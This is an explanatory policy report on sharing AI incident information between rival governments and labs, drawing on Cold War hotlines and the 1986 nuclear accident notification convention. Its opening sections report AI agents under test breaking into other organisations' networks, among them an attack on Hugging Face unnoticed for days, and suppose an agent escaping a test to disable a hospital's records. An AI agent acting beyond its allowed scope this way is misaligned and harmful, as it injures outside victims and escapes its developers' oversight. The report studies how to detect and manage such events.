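# Sharing AI incident data between rival states and competing labs: standing multilateral frameworks and ad hoc arrangements

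## What AI incident sharing is and why it is hard

AI incident sharing is the exchange of information about events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It takes place among the companies that build such systems, the governments that oversee those companies, and other governments whose citizens the harm may reach. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had comparable arrangements for decades, but the practice is new in AI. The most important kind of sharing in a crisis is telling a rival, within hours, about an event that makes one's own side look careless or hostile, and there is hardly any record of this in AI. There are two competing approaches to the problem. A standing framework is a set of rules on who tells whom what, when and how, which states agree on before any crisis and keep in force. An ad hoc arrangement is contact that the parties improvise during or just after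 an incident, with no prior rules.

Suppose a company in country A builds an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a task. One night the agent breaks into the network of a hospital group in country B, A's rival, and by morning the wards cannot open patient records. B's officials can see that the traffic came from servers in A, but not whether A's intelligence service sent the agent, criminals stole or rented it, or it got out of a badly configured test without anyone in A noticing. Retaliation might be defensible in the first case but would be disastrous in the last. B has hours to decide, and it has every reason to doubt the people in A who are best placed to explain what happened.

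SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems by a group of AI agents, apparently with little human steering. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, but the account of how autonomous it was comes from Dream, the Israeli security firm that disclosed it. The same summer, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations with no human attacker behind them. Amigo (2026) observes that these break-ins were not cyberattacks in the classic sense because nobody acted with clear hostile intent, and it is unsettled who is responsible for them.

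### What the victim cannot see

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution, the finding of who or what was responsible for an incident, into three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. B's evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, a reference work by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, under which even an origin in a government's own infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" against that state. The servers in the hospital case may belong to a private firm, which would make the evidence weaker still. The question of who commanded the deployment may never be answered. The paper finds it unanswerable for Chinese offensive cyber operations because no public record documents who gives the orders.

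The developer may know as little about an incident as the victim does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face reported the attack and warned its customers, including OpenAI. OpenAI realised only four days later that the attack was coming from its own servers, according to *Into the endgame*, a newsletter from the campaign group PauseAI. If A is silent on the first morning, B therefore cannot tell whether A is concealing the incident or does not yet know about its own role.

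The speed at which AI incidents can spread makes all of this worse. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that an AI malfunction could cross connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that an autonomous cyber operation could start a crisis between nuclear powers before anyone has clarified intent, if it spreads beyond its intended scope or the other side misreads it as aimed at its nuclear command systems. The article considers this improbable and acknowledges that decades of state hacking have rarely led to serious escalation. But it attributes that record partly to human operators' ability to pause or call off an operation, a safeguard that autonomy removes. It also lists healthcare providers among the institutions that already struggle to keep up with good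 defensive practice, so a hospital is a plausible victim.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

Before A can tell B about an incident, the two need some shared idea of what one is. The most widely discussed text comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

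- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused such harm but did not, and risks that have not yet produced any event.

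The definition classifies incidents by their effects, regardless of motive. Malfunctions, deliberate misuse and unforeseen interactions between AI agents all qualify, so B could classify the hospital break-in without first establishing who was responsible. But the definition is so broad that it can also include training a model on copyrighted material, which no government would want reported through an emergency call.

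Perset and Aranda add a higher grade, the serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A hospital outage that technicians repair in a day is not irreversible, so it would have to qualify on other grounds, most likely serious harm to a patient. Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently. That flexibility is sensible between friendly regulators, but a rival could use it to justify not reporting an incident.

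Wei and Heim (2025) define "incident" and "hazard" differently in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counting near misses as incidents and reserving "hazard" for a condition of the system itself. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two governments could therefore use different terms for the same failed break-in while both correctly following their own definitions.

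The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, based on its own definitions. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the entries come from news reports and that the organisation expects to capture only a subset of what happens. An event that a company or ministry keeps quiet will not appear.

### Sharing, reporting, responding, notifying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper's scheme omits notification, the time-critical message from one state to another, or to an international body,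 that an incident has occurred. The last row of the table adds it for comparison.

| Activity | When | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, outside emergencies | Many ways, among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, within a fixed period | One way, usually from company to authority | Oversight |
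| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the incident | Containment and repair |
| Notification | Within hours, often before anyone knows the cause | From one state to another, or to an international body | Warning the other side and heading off a misreading |

Notification is as urgent as incident response, but the parties have no common employer or contract to make them cooperate. It resembles incident reporting, except that a state that hides an incident from its rival usually risks only discovery, whereas a company that hides one from its regulator risks a penalty. The receiver may also be considering retaliation while it reads the notification.

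Several of the Forum's warnings also apply to states. Deadlines set as if the root cause were already known produce premature, unreliable reports. An office that can receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them. Firms will share less if voluntary sharing exposes them to mandatory reporting duties. The Forum's preference for narrow definitions should be treated with some caution, because its members would bear those duties.

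### Four relations

Incident data can pass between companies, from a company to a government, between allied governments, or between rival governments, and each route has different obstacles.

Companies worry about competition, trade secrets and antitrust law. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum reports concrete improvements in the first year but doesn't describe them. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum.

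Companies and governments struggle to share incident data because one side holds most of it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that private firms control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. The usual remedy is a law that requires companies to report incidents by a deadline.

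Allied governments start with more trust. According to the same paper, from the London policy institute Chatham House, joint rapid-response teams are most feasible inside a bloc, a group of states aligned on security and technology. The paper proposes building them on the network of national AI safety institutes (state bodies that test advanced models) and on existing intelligence-sharing agreements. Rival governments have no such foundation, and they are the least able to verify that the other party's account of an incident is true and complete.

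In the hospital case, the developer has to warn A's government, which has to warn B's government, which has to warn the hospital. The step most likely to fail is not necessarily the one between the rival governments. During the four days when OpenAI did not know that its own servers were attacking Hugging Face, it could not have sent a warning over any crisis line, however good.

### Six design choices

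Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries along seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports, how close to harm an event must come before it is reported, whether the law requires the report, and what happens afterwards. They were considering domestic systems, where a legislature can require reporting. Rivals can rarely compel each other to report, and the speed and wording of a message matter more between them. With those adjustments, six choices describe any arrangement, whether a military crisis line or a reporting statute, and each can go wrong in a different way.

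1. Trigger, the condition that, once met, calls for a notification or report. If it is vague, each party will find that its own event falls just short.
2. Deadline. A short one forces guesses, and a long one delivers the truth after the victim has acted.
3. Content of the message. The receiver can do nothing with a thin message, but a full one may teach a rival how to repeat the attack.
4. Recipient, ideally a point of contact: a named office, reachable at any hour, that sends and receives notifications. Otherwise the warning reaches someone with no power to act on it.
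5. Confidentiality. Senders who expect a leak leave out the embarrassing part, which is often the useful part.
6. What follows a report. Penalties deter the honest reporter, and if nothing ever follows, people stop bothering.

These choices affect one another. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary system meant for learning fails if the prospect of fines deters the people who know most from reporting. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator, runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. States may face a similar choice. A government that expects its notification to be used as an admission of fault in a later claim for damages will word it cautiously or not send it.

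What the message should contain depends on its purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory: title, description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional. That is reasonable for a form that anyone may fill in and that serves mainly to build up evidence over time. But the optional items are most of what B's officials need on the first morning.

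If the duty to report falls on developers alone, triggers will also miss incidents that leave no signal in any developer's systems, and better drafting cannot fix this. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that came to light only through national intelligence and investigative journalism. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its thresholds on ten incidents, including one such case in which a Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data.

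### Rules in advance, or a call when the need arises

Supporters of standing rules first point to the lack of time in a crisis. The Chatham House paper argues that decision-makers should not negotiate from scratch, and that complete improvisation is likely to take too long for an AI crisis. It recommends drafting treaties and protocols in advance, and cites the amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases), which existed in full draft years before states agreed to it at Kigali in 2016. The example does not quite fit, because it concerns how quickly states conclude a treaty once the politics allow it, while a warning has to arrive the same day.

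The stronger argument is probably that an agreed channel makes misreading less likely. If A's message comes through an agreed office in an agreed form, B at least knows what kind of message it is. An unexpected call from A's ministry on the morning of an attack could look like an excuse or a delaying tactic. Shared terms also help, and Perset and colleagues warn that aligning national reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient.

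However, two governments can open a channel without waiting for a hundred others to agree on what an incident is. Neither has to admit anything in front of third parties, allow inspections or get a treaty through a legislature, so rivals find such terms easier to accept. Even the Chatham House paper acknowledges that consensus-driven multilateral settings are likely to move too slowly for an emergency, while diplomats in back-channels, away from political pressure and scrutiny, can respond quickly and directly.

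The Cold War offers some evidence for small channels but hardly any for improvised ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) credits the successful management of Cold War crises partly to bilateral channels. But the superpowers developed those channels over decades of crises, and their leaders had hours to decide, whereas AI may leave only seconds.

The dispute often conflates how many parties take part with whether they agreed on rules before the incident. A hotline with agreed procedures between two rivals is a standing framework with two members, and a hurried conference call among twenty ministers is an ad hoc arrangement. A case where two states handled an incident well may therefore support either side, depending on what they had agreed beforehand. The Chatham House paper proposes combining the approaches, using multilateral meetings to establish common language and red lines,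 and back-channels to carry urgent messages. B's officials would then still call A directly, but only if someone had set up the number before the break-in.

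## Crisis lines and incident agreements between rival powers

When the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the two governments had no direct line to each other. President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). At one of the tensest moments, Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and were guessing what Moscow wanted. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Radio Moscow, partly because that was faster than a cable.

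This was an ad hoc arrangement between rivals, and the crisis ended without a war. Miller attributes that to "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck". The two leaders also had nearly two weeks, enough time to correct a misreading before anyone acted on it. If Kennedy had had only hours to decide, he might have acted on the wrong letter.

### The 1963 hotline

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. Thomas Schelling, a strategist, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had suggested one to American officials in 1958 (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Moscow also liked the idea, but in 1962 it was offering better communications only as part of a programme for general disarmament. In December 1962 Washington proposed the line as a separate agreement. Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed in June.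 The line opened on 30 August, less than nine months after the proposal, probably partly because the agreement contained almost nothing to disagree about.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the line required each government to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The annex specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the embassies delivered the tapes for the encryption machines. The negotiators preferred text to a telephone because it gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of outbursts and bad translations.

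The memorandum set no real trigger for sending a message. The line was "for use in time of emergency", and the United States had argued in its proposal that listing the emergencies in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. The memorandum also set no deadline, required content or follow-up. Of the six design choices, the two governments had settled only the recipient and the confidentiality of a message. They had a standing framework, but it was minimal and neither had a duty to use it.

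### Six days in June 1967

For almost four years the hotline carried only New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a privately run website. The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages before the fighting stopped on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Historians can read all of them, so that week provides the best evidence on how a crisis line works.

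The most successful exchange followed Israel's attack on the USS Liberty in the Mediterranean on 8 June. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an American entry into the war. Kosygin, who had not known of the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

In an exchange two days earlier, Johnson denied a charge, repeated in Soviet media, that American planes were taking part in the Israeli attack. He told Kosygin to check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and Simon and Simon found that the accusation then disappeared from the Soviet press. Moscow could verify Johnson's denial without trusting him because it had ships close enough to see. But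 Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge.

Johnson's word carried less weight when it concerned another country's forces. On 10 June he relayed assurances that Israel was ceasing fire in Syria, and Kosygin replied that he had information to the contrary. Johnson could not vouch for Israel's actions as he could for his own fleet's, and a government passing on a company's account of an AI incident may have the same difficulty.

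The line was also fast that morning. Kosygin threatened "necessary actions, including military" if Israel did not stop. According to the transmission records in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, his message left Moscow at 8:48, Washington time, and reached Johnson in translation at 9:05. Johnson's reply went out at 9:39. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson's tone was calm, although he had ordered the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

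Other sources of information were too slow. Moscow had told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention. The leaders finished the exchange that the answer was meant to inform before the lunch took place. The line was also poorly suited to negotiation. On 6 June, while the leaders were still exchanging messages about ceasefire terms, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to simpler terms in New York. According to a recollection in the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson's advisers believed that Kosygin now wanted to back away from those terms, and they decided to take advantage of the mismatch.

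The hotline's worst failure came before the war, when nobody used it between 12 May and 4 June as Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed a strait that Israel regarded as vital. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message was a delaying tactic that Moscow had drafted before the fighting began. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already losing badly. This evidence is circumstantial, and they concede that Soviet leaders may have been behind on the news. American leaders later used the line tactically. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he used it in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan.

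### Listing the emergencies

In 1971 the two governments did what the American negotiators had thought unnecessary in 1962, and agreed on triggers. A summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for nuclear disarmament, gives three:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects on an early warning system, if they create a risk of nuclear war;
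- a planned missile launch beyond the launching country's territory and towards the other party.

The first two call for immediate notice and the third for advance notice. The parties would use the hotline for "situations requiring prompt clarification," according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) account of the agreement.

The word "unexplained" in the *Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Nuclear War* is valuable because it allows the agreement to require an immediate warning without forcing a government to guess the cause. The agreement's weakness is that each side judges its own safeguards. Article 1 requires each party to improve them only "as it deems necessary", and nobody inspects the result.

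In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The second trigger arguably covered the event, but the Soviet government kept it secret for the rest of the Cold War. After Petrov's decision there was no immediate danger to warn about, and disclosure would have revealed an embarrassing fault in a system on which Soviet deterrence depended. A duty to notify may well fail to reveal near misses of this kind, even between states that take the duty seriously.

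### Navy to navy

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea for much of the 1960s. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons, and to use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Each side must give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger navigation. The navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, and officers from both sides meet every year to review the past year's complaints.

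The two governments' arrangement was a good answer to the sixth design choice, what happens after a report. A captain's misconduct led to an uncomfortable private conversation among naval officers, with no court or press conference. According to Miller, the aim was for the navies to sort out tactical mishaps before they could become a crisis. The annual reviews continued after détente ended and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

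In February 1988, however, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a disputed right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed. Neither crew had misunderstood the other. The agreement had rules to prevent accidents and recklessness, but naval officers could not settle a legal dispute in which one government intended its ships to make contact.

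### A staffed office, and the rocket of 1995

The hotline had operators and two leaders but no permanent institution behind it. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed at all times. They sit well below the heads of government. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a diplomat directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy.

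The centres mostly carry routine notices required by arms control agreements, in fixed formats so that staff can translate them and pass them on without interpreting them. Under a 1988 agreement, each side announces the launch of a strategic ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) also requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two sides' strategic arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

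| Design choice | Hotline, with the 1971 agreement | Incidents at Sea agreement | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Emergency"; from 1971 also listed nuclear events | Collisions, damage and other incidents; planned dangerous activities | Launches, exercises and other events in arms control agreements |
| Deadline | Immediate for the listed incidents | 3–5 days ahead for dangerous activities | 24 hours ahead for launches, 14 days for the exercise |
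| Content | Free text | What happened, or where and when the danger will be | Fixed formats |
| Recipient | Head of government | Naval attaché | Duty staff in the other capital |
| Confidentiality | Encrypted | Private talks between navies | Dedicated government link |
| What follows | Nothing prescribed | Annual review by naval officers | Regular meetings between the centres |

This system did not cover the rocket that alarmed Russia on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Weeks earlier, Norway had notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, through diplomatic channels, but the notice did not reach the crews who watched Russia's early warning radars. They saw a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian Sea region on a path that a missile from an American submarine could have taken. The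 alarm went up the chain of command until it activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could have authorised a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard as planned.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous the incident was, and some doubt that Yeltsin came close to a decision, but nobody disputes that the notice failed. Norway had met every reasonable standard for trigger, deadline and content, but the recipient had no reliable way to pass the message to the people who needed it. The 1988 agreement did not apply because it covered the strategic missiles of two countries, and this was a research rocket from a third.

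### Washington and Beijing

In 1971 an analysis for Kissinger, who was preparing the American opening to China, recommended a hotline because Beijing could easily accept one "without encumbering it with extraneous political conditions". Miller, who found the memo, notes that setting one up took nearly three decades. The leaders' hotline dates from April 1998. That year the United States and China also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which commits their armed forces to regular talks on safety at sea and in the air but contains none of the rules of conduct that the Soviet and American navies had agreed on. The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008.

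Karson and Koh list the usual failures. China did not answer calls on the hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. It also did not use the telephone link in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, or in 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. They add that setting up a call on the link requires 48 hours' notice.

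The evidence for these claims is uneven. The silence of 1999 and 2001 is well established. President Bill Clinton did not speak to Jiang Zemin until a week after the bombing, and President George W. Bush did not speak to Jiang at all while China held the American aircrew in 2001. It is less certain that the unanswered calls went over the hotline. The evidence is strongest for 2023, because both sides described the episode publicly. The Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call between the defence ministers, and China's defence ministry confirmed this and said the American use of force had created the wrong atmosphere. In 2022 China openly cancelled several sets of military talks, including the meetings under the maritime agreement, but Karson and Koh acknowledge that it never formally suspended the telephone link. The 48-hour figure rests on their secondary account, so it should carry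 little weight on its own. If it is right, the link can be used to schedule conversations but is of little use in an emergency.

Chinese leaders do not respond to American calls in a crisis until they have agreed among themselves on what caused it, who is to blame and what outcome they want, according to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), a manual based on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants. Responses are also delayed because subordinates are slow to pass bad news upwards, and the military and the foreign ministry coordinate poorly. American officials tend to read the silence as hostility. An early American request for a call between presidents can make things worse, because it forces the Chinese president to take a hard public line before he has settled on a policy. The manual suggests that decisions have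 probably become quicker under Xi Jinping, though outsiders cannot be sure. It also reports a deliberate motive for silence, an argument within the Chinese military that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it.

The 2001 crisis ended through an improvised exchange. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, wrote a letter to China's foreign minister saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the death of the Chinese pilot and for the plane's landing on Hainan without permission. Beijing could present this as an apology while Washington denied that it was one, and China released the 24 crew members after eleven days. The wording mattered far more than the speed. Miller argues more generally that a hotline's speed and clarity can be a drawback when both sides need ambiguity to back down. But in 2001 the crew were safe on the ground while the diplomats drafted, and the situation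 was not worsening by the hour.

### When two-party contact worked

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat the maritime agreement as a precedent. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a channel if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. The Soviet record largely supports these conditions, and the navies' experience suggests a fourth, that counterparts share a profession. None of these conditions has been enough by itself, and at least one may not be necessary.

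The hotline emerged from the disarmament talks because its scope was narrow, and narrow scope probably helped the launch notices survive 2023. The maritime talks between the United States and China are also very narrow, but China cancelled them to punish the United States over Taiwan, and may have chosen them partly because it had little to lose by stopping them. Narrow scope also leaves gaps, as the Norwegian rocket showed. An agreement that covers only two countries and one class of missile requires no one to report anything else.

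Professional counterparts can understand messages that a president may not, and they can settle small matters without involving anyone's prestige. But a colonel or duty officer can only speak if the political leadership allows it, and in China in 2001 the military was part of the problem, because the information that reached senior leaders was probably late and distorted. The Liberty exchange worked between two politicians with no intermediary institution, because the message was simple and factual and the recipient had the authority to act on it.

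Routine use seems to keep a crisis line in good order without giving either side a reason to keep it open in a quarrel. People who talk every week know the equipment, the vocabulary and each other. The line between American and Russian air operations centres over Syria reportedly carried up to ten or twelve calls a day about keeping aircraft apart. North and South Korea also use their line daily, but the North stops answering when tension rises. A line can also work without routine use, as the Moscow hotline did in its first real test after carrying no earlier business.

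Most of the successes depended on the two sides having similar fears. After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers feared a nuclear war that neither had chosen. The United States and China have not shared a fear in quite this way. American officials worry mainly about accidents and escalation once a crisis has begun. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese officials have resisted improving crisis management unless the talks also address the American policies they believe cause the crises. Beijing may see a channel that makes close encounters safer as helping the United States, which keeps sending the planes involved.

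Karson and Koh therefore treat roughly equal fear on both sides as the best protection for their proposed AI channel. They are probably right on this record, but May 1967 is a reason not to rely on such fear. Both governments feared nuclear war and had a working line to prevent one, yet neither sent a message over it during the three weeks when their allies were preparing to fight.

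## The nuclear accident notification convention of 1986

The crisis lines between Washington and Moscow dealt with weapons and served only those two governments. They did not require the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about an accident at a civilian power station, and it did not warn them after the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. The accident led within five months to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, in which rival blocs accepted a standing duty to warn each other through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

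### Sixty-eight hours

The times below are Moscow time, two hours ahead of Sweden and one ahead of Finland. The Soviet entries draw on 10 News' *Chernobyl* (2016) and Time magazine, and the Finnish ones on Sipponen. The Swedish ones come from a log kept by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, and from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

| Moscow time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
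|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 | 0 | Reactor 4 explodes |
| 26 April, 3:12 | 2 | An alarm sounds at a distant Soviet army base, and a general sends troops |
| 27 April, 16:50 | 39 | A Finnish research station gets a reading beyond its instrument's range, and staff blame the instrument |
| 27 April, after 21:40 | 44 | A Finnish military station records raised radiation |
| 28 April, 9:00 | 56 | Staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, find radioactivity on an engineer's shoes |
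| 28 April, about 12:00 | 59 | Forsmark's readings reach the Swedish radiation institute |
| 28 April, about 15:00 | 62 | Swedish defence scientists report a reactor accident and five possible Soviet sites |
| 28 April, 21:00 | 68 | Soviet television broadcasts a four-sentence statement |

A one-sentence notice from Moscow over the weekend would have spared Sweden several hours of responding to a suspected domestic accident on 28 April. Forsmark's managers assumed that one of their reactors was leaking. They evacuated some 700 people, prepared to shut a reactor down and gave notice of cuts in power sales to Norway, while an oil-fired station got orders to start up as a replacement. At Studsvik, a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, managers suspected one of their own laboratories.

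Sweden traced the radiation using a network of sensitive air samplers that its defence research institute ran to verify bans on nuclear weapons tests. When the institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 Swedish time, its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The ratios between radioactive isotopes showed that the source was a reactor accident, and that morning's wind tracks led back over the Baltic republics and Belarus to Ukraine. Within about 45 minutes, the scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and narrowed the source to five sites, including Chernobyl. Fighter aircraft and a navy helicopter then sampled the cloud.

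According to Time, Soviet officials spent six hours that day telling the Scandinavians that nothing had happened. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met the same day. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a translated record of the meeting, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev calls for a quick statement and nobody objects. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, points out that the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggests giving special information to friendly countries that buy Soviet reactors, but nobody proposes warning Sweden, Finland or Poland.

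An unnamed source later told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Gorbachev had wanted to publish details at once, but that most of the Politburo preferred to say as little as possible. The minutes record no such split, although members may have argued over the wording elsewhere. The statement acknowledged an accident, a damaged reactor and people receiving help, and announced a government commission, but it did not give the time of the accident or any information about the radiation.

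Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross the border. That may be true of the first day, but it is harder to believe of 28 April, when the prime minister told the Politburo that the cloud had reached Vilnius, hundreds of kilometres to the north-west, the previous day. Another speaker at the same meeting, however, said it had spread only 60 kilometres, so the leadership may have been confused as well as secretive.

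Swedish instruments could measure the radioactive release from the reactor but not the harm to people near it. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported from Moscow that Western diplomats feared a high death toll and that nobody could check the number independently. Some early press reports claimed thousands of deaths. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, later put deaths from radiation at about 30.

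### A treaty in five months

Austria's chancellor proposed a notification convention in mid-May. Government experts drafted it at the IAEA in four weeks during July and August, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), and 94 delegations adopted it by consensus on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately. Only three states had to accept it as binding for it to enter into force, and the first three were Czechoslovakia, a Warsaw Pact member, and Denmark and Norway, both NATO members. The convention took effect on 27 October. Several states, including the Soviet Union, China and Britain, had promised to apply it even before it bound them.

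The two blocs did not need to be on good terms to agree on the convention. John Herrington, the American energy secretary, told the conference that the session would have been unnecessary if one country had met its international responsibilities. He then said that the United States was ready to sign.

The drafters could also build on voluntary guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984. The Soviet Union had helped write them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), but they had not produced a prompt warning in April. Asked what difference a treaty would have made, Blix replied that guidelines and obligations are not the same. He was right, but a government afraid of embarrassment might not have obeyed an obligation either.

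Governments in both blocs also worried that the public would turn against nuclear power, which then supplied about 15% of the world's electricity. A notification treaty was a way to restore confidence with few concessions, partly because the delegates left out the questions that would have required larger ones. The Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation for contaminated food in Western Europe. Several countries wanted a duty to disclose accidents with nuclear weapons. The Netherlands asked governments to report voluntarily any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, whether or not contamination was likely to cross a border. The conference referred such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix called the text the common denominator achievable that day.

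### What the convention requires

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has only 17 articles, about half of them procedural. It settles the six design choices as follows.

| Design choice | 1986 convention |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and could affect radiation safety in another state |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the first notice and "promptly" for details, with no number of hours |
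| Content | What happened, when and where; then eight listed items |
| Recipient | The IAEA and the states that are or may be affected |
| Confidentiality | Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence |
| What follows | Updates and replies to questions; no inspection, penalty or compensation |

Article 1, which defines when a state must notify others, is the weakest part of the convention. It covers accidents at private as well as state facilities, and at "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face includes reactors in warships. But the duty applies only if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the convention sets no threshold for significance. The government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether the release qualifies, often with poor information and a strong interest in the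 answer.

Article 2 divides notification into two stages. The first notice needs only the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident, so a government can send it before anyone understands what happened. The second stage, detailed in Article 5, covers the facility, the assumed or established cause, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results, protective measures, and how the release will probably develop. A government has to provide only what it knows at the time, and then keep other governments up to date. The drafters allowed for good-faith mistakes by accepting an "assumed" cause. The Soviet statement of 28 April would have provided little of this information beyond the name of the plant.

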